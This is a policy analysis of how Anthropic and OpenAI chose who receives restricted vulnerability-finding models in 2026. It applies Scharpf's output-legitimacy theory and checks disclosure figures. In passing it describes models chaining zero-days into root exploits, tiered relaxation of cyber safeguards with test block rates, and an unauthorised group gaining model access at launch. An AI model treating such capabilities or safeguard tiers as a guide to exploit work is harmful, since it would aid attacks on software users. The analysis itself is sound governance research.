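# Do good results give AI developers the right to choose who receives vulnerability-finding models?

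## How AI developers came to choose who gets vulnerability-finding models

Vulnerability-finding models are AI systems that can read a program's code, find security flaws in it and often write attacks that exploit them. In 2026 two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, decided that some of their models were too dangerous to offer to everyone for this work, and began choosing which organisations could use them. Anthropic's scheme, Project Glasswing, opened in April with about 50 organisations. In October, when Anthropic merged it into a larger programme, the company said its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026).

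A result like that can be used to argue that the company has chosen well and may therefore go on choosing. Political theorists use the term "output legitimacy" for a right to decide that rests on how well the decisions solve problems for the people affected. Evaluating the argument requires some terms from computer security and an account of who made each choice, because the US government was involved in several of them.

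### Flaws, fixes and disclosure

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make the software do something its owner does not want. An exploit is the code or series of steps that does this. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes an example of each. In OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model found several flaws and chained them into an exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The flaws in both cases were zero-days, meaning that the software's developers did not know about them. A candidate finding is a suspected flaw that a model has reported and no person has yet checked.

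A patch is a change to the code that removes a flaw. The software's maintainers write it and release a new version, which every user then has to install. A flaw is "patched upstream" once the maintainers have released the fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. A machine stays open to attack until its owner installs the update, and a careful attacker can learn from the patch where the flaw was.

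Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the maintainers privately, give them time to prepare a patch, and then publish the details. Reporting privately keeps the details from attackers, while a deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers. The customary limit is 90 days, a convention that Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, did much to establish in the 2010s. Anthropic's own disclosure policy has a 90-day window, so its count of patched flaws can lag its count of reported ones by months. For many flaws that were still unpatched in April, the company published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the details in the meantime.

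Published flaws usually have an identifier. The most common is a CVE number, from the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. For example, CVE-2026-26980 is a flaw in the publishing system Ghost. It is one of two flaws credited to Anthropic that The Hacker News lists as exploited in the wild, meaning that someone used them in a real attack. GitHub, which hosts the code of many open-source projects, also issues security advisories, with identifiers that begin with "GHSA". A flaw may have both identifiers. Maintainers fix some flaws quietly and issue neither, so no list of identifiers includes every fix.

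Defenders and attackers look for software flaws in the same way. Defenders often build an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real, and attackers build the same thing. But attackers then have an advantage, because they need only one unpatched machine to break in, while defenders need a maintainer to write a fix and all the users to install it. Anthropic therefore argued for a restricted release largely on the grounds that chosen defenders would get the model first and could use the head start to find and fix what they could. In June the company estimated that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

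A developer has the power to choose by default, because the model runs on its own servers or those of a few cloud companies, and customers can use it only through an account, which the developer can refuse. In this report, a recipient is an organisation that the developer gives access to a restricted model, and allocation is the choice of recipients. A developer can build the model or run the scans well and still allocate access badly.

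### April: Anthropic chooses, and the White House objects

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and the model behind it, Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available. Eleven organisations joined as launch partners: Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and all of them could scan their own code and open-source code. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

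According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, Anthropic briefed federal officials beforehand, including the Commerce Department and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, but decided unilaterally who would be on this first list. In its launch text, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term. Despite the restriction, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement.

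Within weeks, Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of around 120, and the White House opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dispute. Lowenkron and Anderson then confirmed it for Bloomberg in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, citing an administration official who said on condition of anonymity that members of the administration had told Anthropic they disagreed.

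There is therefore good evidence that the objection happened, but weaker evidence for the reasons, which come from the Journal's unnamed sources. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) gives concern about security as one reason and, as another, a worry that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 70 more customers without hindering the government's own use of the model. Anthropic denied the second. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and talks with the government about admitting more parties were continuing.

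The government and Anthropic had been in dispute for months. Anthropic had refused to give the military unconditional use of its models, and in February the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. A federal court in California blocked the Pentagon's measures in March. When the government objected, it was therefore using Mythos, protecting national security and opposing Anthropic in court, and outsiders cannot tell which of these roles most influenced the objection. Published accounts describe a disagreement but no formal order. Even so, the list stayed at about 50 until June, which looks like the result of an informal veto, though Anthropic may have had its own reasons to wait.

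### June: a joint expansion, then a government shutdown

On 2 June Anthropic went well past the number that the White House had resisted. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were much better represented than before. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic did not name them, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that they included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Sources told the trade publication CyberScoop that they also included the security vendors Netskope and Rubrik.

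Anthropic wrote that the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. This seems to have been the developer's decision, made with the government's agreement. It is not public what form that agreement took. Officials may have reviewed the names one by one, or they may have just stopped objecting.

Hours after the announcement, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*, the order set up a voluntary framework for developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before public release. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class technology for the general public. It blocks high-risk cybersecurity requests and passes them to a weaker model. The less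 restricted version, Mythos 5, went only to Glasswing recipients.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw both models. Glasswing recipients lost Mythos 5 and the public lost Fable 5. On 1 July *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the department had allowed Anthropic to reactivate them, and both came back. The government alone made both decisions. The June executive order had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that developers now work under one in practice.

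### August: access to results without access to the model

Anthropic next widened access by giving customers Mythos 5's findings without letting them prompt the model. It reasoned that most of the danger arises when a person can type instructions directly to the model, and that someone who receives only a finished product, such as a suggested patch, can do much less harm. So on 21 August it began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a code-scanning service for its Enterprise customers. The customer picks a code repository that it owns, and Mythos 5 scans it and returns each finding with a category, a confidence rating, a severity rating and a proposed fix, which a person must approve.

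In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic also promised to build the model into other companies' security products on the same principle, and offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. It presented these steps as its own, but wrote that it was expanding direct access through Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government".

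### October: three tiers

Until autumn 2026, Anthropic ran two programmes. Glasswing gave Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software. The original Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, the company's widely available models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) merged them into one programme with three tiers and an open application form. All three tiers include Mythos models but differ in how much work the safeguards allow.

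| Tier | Work it adds | Who may apply | Approved users | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Anthropic |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing (simulated break-ins) and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Anthropic |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | Anthropic with the US government |

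The Defense and Red Team tiers differ widely in how much attack work they allow. Anthropic ran 50 attack tasks from a test called CyScenarioBench on Claude Opus 5.5. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. At the Defense tier they blocked 46 of the 50. At the Red Team tier they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as without safeguards. An organisation with Defense Access can use the strongest models for analysis and repair, but can make very little use of them for attacks.

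Anthropic and the US government jointly review newcomers to the Specialized tier, the least restricted one, but did not require this review of Glasswing's existing members. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic's help page for applicants, said in October that these members would move into the tier and needed no new approval for current models. The roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic chose on its own in April thus entered the tier without the joint review. The page also lists, in general terms, the considerations that can lead to a refusal.

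Two days after the merger, Anthropic also started the Cyber Mission, which offers free scans to open-source projects that ask for them and sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. When announcing it, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet brought "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", because finding flaws had become much easier than dealing with them.

By early December the programme had the same three tiers and a newer model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic aimed to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though heavy demand was slowing Red Team reviews. It set no target for Specialized Access. Rejected applicants could try again after seven days. Approval covered an organisation's own systems, and a firm that wanted to use the models on its customers' behalf had to apply separately for each service. Stricter login rules for the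 Defense tier were to take effect on 15 December. The December text of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets the company narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI reached a similar structure but started with broader access. In February 2026, two months before Glasswing, it opened Trusted Access for Cyber, which combined automated identity checks for individuals with more permissive models for a limited set of organisations, and it set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work. In April it added tiers and reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with extra training for security tasks, for the highest one. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's short list, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI was aiming for thousands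 of vetted defenders. By August the programme was called Daybreak and had two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main model, without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Daybreak Red offers the more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber. The application form in use in late November, *Request Daybreak Access*, requires identification and a professional reason for wanting the models, and in it OpenAI acknowledges that these checks will not stop all misuse.

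OpenAI picks the members of Daybreak itself, with no public counterpart to the joint review in Anthropic's top tier. Still, it at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In August it also held back a stronger model, Astra, after safety tests showed critical hacking ability. As with Anthropic, the lower tier unlocks little offensive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports tests in which GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, such as building chains of exploits, while the version for Daybreak Blue members responded to 2% and the ordinary public model to 1.5%. Getting help with that kind of work therefore depends almost entirely on being admitted to the upper tier.

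## The claim that good results earn the right to choose, step by step

Anthropic and OpenAI both support their programmes with counts of flaws that defenders have found or fixed. To argue from these counts that developers have a right to choose who receives their models, one needs a theory of when good results give anyone authority. Political scientists have studied for decades whether the European Union can justify its power by solving problems well, because it makes binding decisions for hundreds of millions of people who have little direct control over those decisions.

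### Government by the people and for the people

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy from output legitimacy in 1970, and his book *Governing in Europe* (1999) made the distinction standard in debates about the EU. His *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) explains it through Abraham Lincoln's phrase "government of the people, by the people, for the people". For Scharpf, legitimacy gives people a moral duty to obey a decision even when they dislike it. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, is a right to decide that rests on the participation, representation or consent of the people affected. It creates the duty because the decisions come from the people's own preferences. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, creates the duty because a government can solve problems that its members cannot solve individually, through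 markets or by voluntary cooperation, and they all gain from that.

The words "input" and "output" come from systems theory. In 1965 the political scientist David Easton described a political system that takes in citizens' demands and support and produces government decisions and actions. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010), Vivien Schmidt of Boston University points out that Easton said little about what happens in between. She added a third category, throughput legitimacy, which is how accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation the decision-making process is. A group of mostly German scholars had already used the term, but Schmidt thought it still lacked a general theory.

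The three kinds of legitimacy do not make up for one another equally well. Schmidt and Wood (2019) write in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* that scholars often assume good results can offset a lack of participation, and vice versa. A good process cannot offset bad results in the same way, though a bad process can cast doubt on good ones. Scharpf (2003) was more cautious about trading results for participation, writing in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that in democracies strong performance on one dimension does not fully substitute for deficits in another. A company has no voters, so its claim to choose would have to rest almost entirely on its results.

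Scharpf's idea of output legitimacy also requires more than a good record. In the 2003 paper, it rests on people's trust in institutions that they think will generally produce effective solutions to common problems. A developer whose first list of recipients worked out well has some evidence that it deserves such trust, but it would still need to give people a reason to expect that the next list will be good too.

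### Having the right and being believed to have it

A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it really has the right to decide, and sociological legitimacy if people widely believe that it does. Scharpf's 1998 paper is mainly about the normative kind, and in particular which arguments could establish a moral duty to obey. His 2003 paper starts from the practical effect of shared beliefs, which is that people who think a government is legitimate will comply even when they could easily avoid the penalty. Without such beliefs, a government would either get little done or turn into a police state.

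Fixing many flaws can convince people that a developer has the right to choose who receives its model without establishing that right. Even that belief is hard to infer from behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. They clearly recognised that Anthropic had the power to grant access, but an organisation may well lobby a developer that it thinks has no right to decide.

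### The argument in five premises

The argument that good results give developers the right to choose has at least five steps. The version below is a reconstruction. Anthropic's texts support some of the steps but do not combine them into one argument.

| | Premise | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flaws were fixed and harm was avoided. | "Checking the reported numbers, from suspected flaw to released patch" (fixes); "Estimating how many breaches were prevented" (harm) |
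| 2 | The programme caused this. | "Estimating which patched flaws would have been found and fixed anyway"; "Estimating how many breaches were prevented" |
| 3 | The choice of recipients, and not merely the model's ability, caused it. | "Comparing the chosen recipients with other ways of choosing" |
| 4 | No feasible alternative chooser would have done as well. | "Comparing the chosen recipients with other ways of choosing" |
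| 5 | Whoever achieves this has the right to go on choosing. | "Whether good results can give anyone a right to choose"; "Whether results count without published criteria or consent" |

Each premise can be false even if the earlier ones are true. For example, if maintainers fixed thousands of flaws but would have fixed them in the same months with other tools, premise 1 is true and premise 2 is false. Scharpf saw a similar mistake in national politics, where people who judge a government only by outcomes credit or blame it for unemployment, the stock market and even floods, whether or not it had any influence on them.

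Premise 3 is included because a right to choose recipients has to rest on having chosen them well, not on having built a good model. Premise 4 adds a comparison because a good list of recipients is a weak argument for a particular chooser if a public agency or an open application process would have produced an equally good list.

The first four premises are claims about what happened or would have happened, so evidence can support or undermine them. Premise 5 is a moral principle, so no number of patches can prove it, and someone who accepts the other four can still reject it.

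The claim must also go beyond a company's ordinary freedom to turn customers away. Within limits such as competition and discrimination law, a company may generally decide whom to sell to, whether or not it has been successful. For good results to add anything to that freedom, they must give other people a reason to accept the company's choices. On that reading, a hospital that Anthropic refused would have no good complaint, and a government would have a reason not to override Anthropic's choice of recipients.

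### Who asserts which premise

Anthropic asserts premise 1 in part. In a May update on Glasswing, it reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It argued that repairs to such widely used software reduce the risk for billions of people. Most of its numbers, though, are for flaws found, not flaws repaired. Maintainers had so far patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported to them, partly because many were still within the 90-day disclosure window.

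The update gives one specific case of harm avoided. Someone broke into a bank customer's email account and made spoof phone calls, and Mythos Preview helped the bank, a Glasswing partner, stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. This was a real benefit, but it came from detecting fraud, so it is little evidence of how well Glasswing fixes software flaws, which is its main purpose. By October Anthropic itself conceded that the programme had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Patrick Garrity of the security vendor VulnCheck goes further in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), where he counted only 217 findings marked as fixed out of the 37,966 that Anthropic had reported by November.

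Premise 2 appears most clearly in the August announcement, where Anthropic wrote that Glasswing "gave defenders a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. The May update has some evidence for an effect. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Both are comparisons with the recent past, but supporting premise 2 requires a comparison with what would have happened in the same months without Glasswing, when partners could have used other models that were also improving.

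"This is not a special model," Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in April, as quoted in Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). He expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months, and Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to have the same abilities a year to a year and a half after that. If he was right, Glasswing mostly made fixes happen sooner. That could still be worth a great deal if attackers would otherwise have used the flaws in the meantime.

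Anthropic says much less about premise 3. When it announced the June expansion, it explained its choice of partners by writing that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a good reason to expect the choice to help, but it doesn't show that the choice did help, and none of the announcements compares Anthropic's list with a different one. In them, Anthropic gives most of the credit to the model, writing in the May update that finding flaws has become "vastly more straightforward with Mythos Preview".

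Some of the best-documented results did not depend on which organisations received the model. The 530 reported flaws came from Anthropic's own scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. Those scans would presumably have found the same flaws if Anthropic had admitted a different 50 organisations.

Another part of the May update does suggest that it matters who receives a finding. Within three weeks of the launch of Claude Security, the code-scanning service, customers had used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic said this was faster than the open-source patching because companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. So it probably helps to give such tools to people who can change the code. But Anthropic had not vetted these customers individually, so their success is little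 evidence of its skill in choosing between candidates.

Anthropic does not assert premise 4, and parts of its launch text fit it badly, such as the statement that no one organisation could solve these problems alone. Anthropic also tentatively proposed an independent body for the medium term, but the proposal concerns the work as a whole and does not specify who would choose the recipients. Anthropic's shorter page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, omits the proposal, as do the May, June and August announcements. If Anthropic did hand the choice to such a body, it would no longer need premises 4 and 5.

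OpenAI more or less denied premise 4 a week after Glasswing opened. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred clear, objective criteria and identity checks that it could automate over time. Its scanning tool, Codex Security, had also contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws. If a count of fixes were enough to earn a right to choose, OpenAI could claim that right too, and it favoured a different way of choosing. In practice, however, OpenAI was less open than its principle, since it initially gave its most permissive model only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

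The US government is the other main candidate to make this choice. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Trump administration, which had placed controls on Anthropic's models, had not revealed how it would vet organisations or on what grounds companies would get Mythos. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voiced concern about the government choosing who gets access to top models. This gives premise 4 some support, because the chooser best placed to replace Anthropic was then no more open about its reasons.

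Anthropic does not state premise 5 in any of its four announcements from April to August. It argues that the programme is valuable because the model finds many flaws and would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic's Logan Graham made the second point in Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026), saying that such strong capabilities required a very different way of preparing for security. Axios gave this as the reason for the limited release. The danger is a reason to have a gatekeeper, but it doesn't establish who that should be.

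The June announcement comes closest to premise 5. Anthropic wrote that it planned to expand Glasswing further, named the kinds of organisation it would prioritise, and said the project had taught it a great deal about responding when models cross important thresholds. In effect, it planned to keep choosing recipients and claimed relevant experience. The arrangement is meant to be temporary, since Anthropic said it was working to make Mythos-level abilities generally available once it had strong enough safeguards.

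Some statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are in tension with premise 5. In an interview that Fortune (2025) reported five months before Glasswing, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making decisions about AI. Asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He was speaking about AI in general. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the government should legally be able to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Someone could consistently want a company to choose the recipients and a government to hold a veto, but the company would then have at most a conditional right. Sasha Baker, who leads national security policy at OpenAI, has likewise called for working through democratic institutions and broadening access.

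Outside commentators have come closer to the claim, mostly by describing it. The Next Web concluded that the answer to who should decide, "encoded in Project Glasswing, is that Anthropic decides". In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic for refusing the power that the model's exploits offered, expected Glasswing's results to guide when "we" could widen access, and then asked who counts as "we". In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the analyst Ben Thompson accepted that the cautious release was justified, but someone can agree with that decision and still want another body to make the next one. In *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the Stimson Center, a think tank, wants people to judge access restrictions by their effects on accountability and the concentration of power too.

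### What is missing when a company decides

Scharpf developed output legitimacy for governments, and it depends on conditions that governments usually meet. There must be a defined constituency whose common interest the decisions are meant to serve. Its members must also share what Scharpf calls a "we identity", or the losers will have no reason to accept a sacrifice for the whole. He cites the legal scholar Joseph Weiler's example that if Germany absorbed Denmark, full representation in the German parliament would not console the Danes.

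Anthropic's announcements imply that the programme serves two different groups. The May update refers to billions of end users around the world. The launch text also calls the problem a security priority for democratic states and argues that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. A hospital outside that alliance may run the same Linux servers and receive the same patches, but it is not in the group whose lead the programme is supposed to protect. A list of recipients that favoured American agencies and allied companies could look successful to the United States and its allies but worrying to users elsewhere.

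Output legitimacy also presupposes a shared problem, and Glasswing fits this condition better. A flaw in a common program exposes everyone who runs it, and few of them could find or repair it themselves. But Scharpf also requires that people be unable to solve the problem through markets or voluntary cooperation, because otherwise nobody needs authority over others to solve it. Glasswing is largely voluntary cooperation, since companies agree to join and maintainers are free to ignore the reports they receive. Anthropic imposes decisions mainly on those it refuses access.

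In Scharpf's account, how much justification the refused organisations are owed depends on what they stand to lose. A policy that leaves people better off without harming any important interest needs little justification. If the only effect on them is that they receive patches earlier, Anthropic's choice is close to that kind of policy. A water utility that Anthropic turned down and that then faced attackers with comparable tools would have a much more serious complaint.

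The last presupposition is accountability. Scharpf assumes that office holders may be tempted to serve themselves or their clients, so legitimate government for the people includes courts, individual rights and elections to restrain them. Independent central banks and regulators are the nearest public parallel to a developer with a restricted model, since unelected experts run them. But legislation sets these agencies' purposes and the means they may use, and an ordinary majority can reverse their choices or end their independence. Even the European Central Bank, which is much harder to overrule, has a mandate that elected governments negotiated in a treaty.

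Anthropic has no such mandate for Glasswing. It chose the programme's aim, first recipients and measures of success, and it supplies most of the evidence of how well the programme is working. The government showed in June that it could stop the models, and it now helps review newcomers to the top tier, but being able to stop a programme is not the same as setting its purpose or a standard that others can hold it to.

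Anthropic also has a commercial interest in who receives access. Once the free credits run out, participants pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they send to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it writes. They can buy access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all launch partners. These companies run a great deal of critical software, so almost any sensible chooser would probably have admitted them. A public agency with the same commercial interest would normally have to satisfy an auditor or a court that it had admitted them for that reason.

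## Checking the reported numbers, from suspected flaw to released patch

The first premise is that defenders fixed flaws and avoided harm as a result. The fixes are easier to check than the harm, but only for open-source software, where Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find and what has happened to them. For the flaws Glasswing's partners find in their own products, which make up most of the claimed results, Anthropic has published little more than totals. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, a German-language check of Anthropic's figures, that a flaw Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly patches in its own software never enters the public count.

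### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

As of late November, the latest figures on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard were from 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). They cover findings from the previous twelve months, so the count starts five months before Glasswing opened. They also include findings by Claude models other than Mythos Preview. The table shows them alongside the figures from the first version of the dashboard, from May.

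| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | What Anthropic counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any check |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | Candidates that a security firm tried to reproduce |
| Judged valid | 90.8% of those reviewed | 6,009 (94.2%) | Real flaws, including ones already known |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | Reports with or without an outside check |
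| Acknowledged | | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer answered |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 | Fixes that came after the report |

A candidate finding can reach a maintainer by two routes. On the first, one of six outside firms that Anthropic has engaged reproduces the flaw, rates its severity and writes a report. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of their reports had gone out. Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks the capacity to report many of the confirmed flaws. On the second, Anthropic sends candidates to the maintainer without an outside check, for instance because the maintainer has asked to see every candidate. It had sent 3,225 that way, or 63% of all reports.

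The flaws counted at one stage of the dashboard are not always a subset of those counted at the stage before, though the dashboard looks like a funnel. Most of the reported flaws skipped the review stage. Anthropic also counts a patch whether or not the maintainer replied, so some of the 629 patched flaws may not be among the 3,635 acknowledged ones.

A "true positive" is a finding that an outside firm judged to be real, even if somebody else had already reported the flaw or the maintainer will not fix it because, for example, the code is hard to reach or the project does not try to defend against that kind of attack. A flaw counts as "patched upstream" only if the maintainers released the fix after receiving the report, and users may still not have installed it. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) is slightly looser and requires only that a patch "has landed", which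 could include a fix that maintainers have written but not yet released. Anthropic regards the number of patches as a slower but more reliable proxy for impact than the number of true positives.

### What the 94.2% covers

The outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates by November, and the sample was not random because Anthropic gives priority to findings of high or critical severity. In May, Anthropic reported that reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical. Such findings made up around nine in ten of those reviewed, compared with 27% of all candidates. The software supply-chain company Echo warned, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, that the true-positive rate may describe only the best candidates. Multiplying 37,966 by 94.2% therefore does not give the number of real flaws.

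The experience of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, is a small test of reports that no outside firm had checked. In May, its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, examined five "confirmed" findings from Mythos. After hours of work, three turned out to be false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic by November. VulnCheck gives curl's verdicts on the 34 that had been published: 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were still waiting for a decision. Between 18% and 44% of the 34 are therefore real vulnerabilities, depending on the last nine decisions. The verdicts come from a LinkedIn post by Stenberg, which Cornelißen could not view.

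Curl's rate is not a reliable estimate for the other candidates. Security researchers have examined curl closely for years, so its easier flaws are probably gone. The firms check whether a flaw is real, but maintainers also check whether it threatens their project, so some of the 19 rejected reports might have counted as true positives under Anthropic's rules. Still, the curl reports resemble the thousands of unreviewed candidates more closely than the firms' hand-checked sample does, and they suggest that accuracy outside that sample could be much lower.

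### Which patch rate answers which question

The 629 patches are 12.4% of the flaws that Anthropic reported and 1.7% of the candidates. The 12.4% is the fairer measure of what maintainers do with reports, because they have never seen most of the candidates. The 1.7% is the right figure to compare with a headline about the number of flaws found, since it means that about one candidate in sixty has so far led to a fix. The patches are also 17.3% of the 3,635 acknowledged reports, which roughly indicates how often a maintainer who answers goes on to fix the flaw.

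The patch rate also differs by severity. In May, 75 of the 530 reports of serious flaws had led to a patch, or 14%. Anthropic counted 97 patches in all, so only 22 of the other 1,066 reports had led to one, or 2%. Maintainers seem to be fixing the serious flaws first, as they should, and a single rate for all reports hides this.

The best denominator would be the number of real, distinct flaws that maintainers had known about for at least 90 days and were willing to fix. Anthropic does not publish that number, and outsiders cannot calculate it because the dashboard does not separate patches for checked reports from patches for unchecked ones.

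### Anthropic's reasons for the low count

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still inside the 90-day disclosure window, some maintainers were patching without publishing an advisory, and the reports were adding to an already overloaded security ecosystem. The later figures allow a rough test of each.

The 90-day window explains part of the gap between reports and patches. Patches rose quickly, from 97 in May to 421 in the update of 26 August. But by that date, all 1,596 of the May reports were more than 90 days old. Even if all 421 patches were for May reports, only 26% of those reports would have led to a fix, and some of the patches must have been for later reports. The share of valid reports that were fixed could be higher, because some of the unchecked May reports were probably false positives or duplicates. Still, a large majority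 of the May reports seem to have passed the deadline without a patch that Anthropic knew about.

The overall patch rate has since fallen. When Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's records in early September for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, about 2,300 flaws were listed as reported or fixed. With 421 patched, the rate was about 18%. Two months later it was 12.4%. Maintainers had released 208 more fixes, but Anthropic had more than doubled the number of reports. Roughly half of the reports counted by November were therefore less than ten weeks old, and their patch rate may still rise.

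Anthropic probably does miss some patches, as its second reason implies, since it relies partly on Claude to search for fixes that maintainers never announced. VulnCheck independently tracks every CVE it can attribute to Anthropic, using CVE records, GitHub advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and manual searches. It had found 442 by November, compared with 230 on the dashboard. Even if Anthropic had missed a patch for each of the 212 extra CVEs, the rate would rise only to about 16.5%, so undercounting cannot account for most of the gap.

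That leaves the overload, and the evidence for it has grown. As early as May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Anthropic wrote in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that already had a patch. If the rest had taken about as long, most of the May reports would have had a fix by the end of June.

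The other bottleneck is at Anthropic. In June, Garrity (2026) estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the company would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidates at its pace until then. Anthropic has since reported candidates faster, but its models have found them faster still, and the number that had not reached a maintainer grew from about 21,400 in May to about 32,900 in November. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings.

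OSS Scanner, the service Anthropic launched in that October post, gets around this bottleneck by sending findings to projects that sign up, without human review. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and many projects are overwhelmed. Maintainers who join do the checking themselves. This may well lead to more fixes in total, but it should also lower the patch rate, because more of the reports will be wrong.

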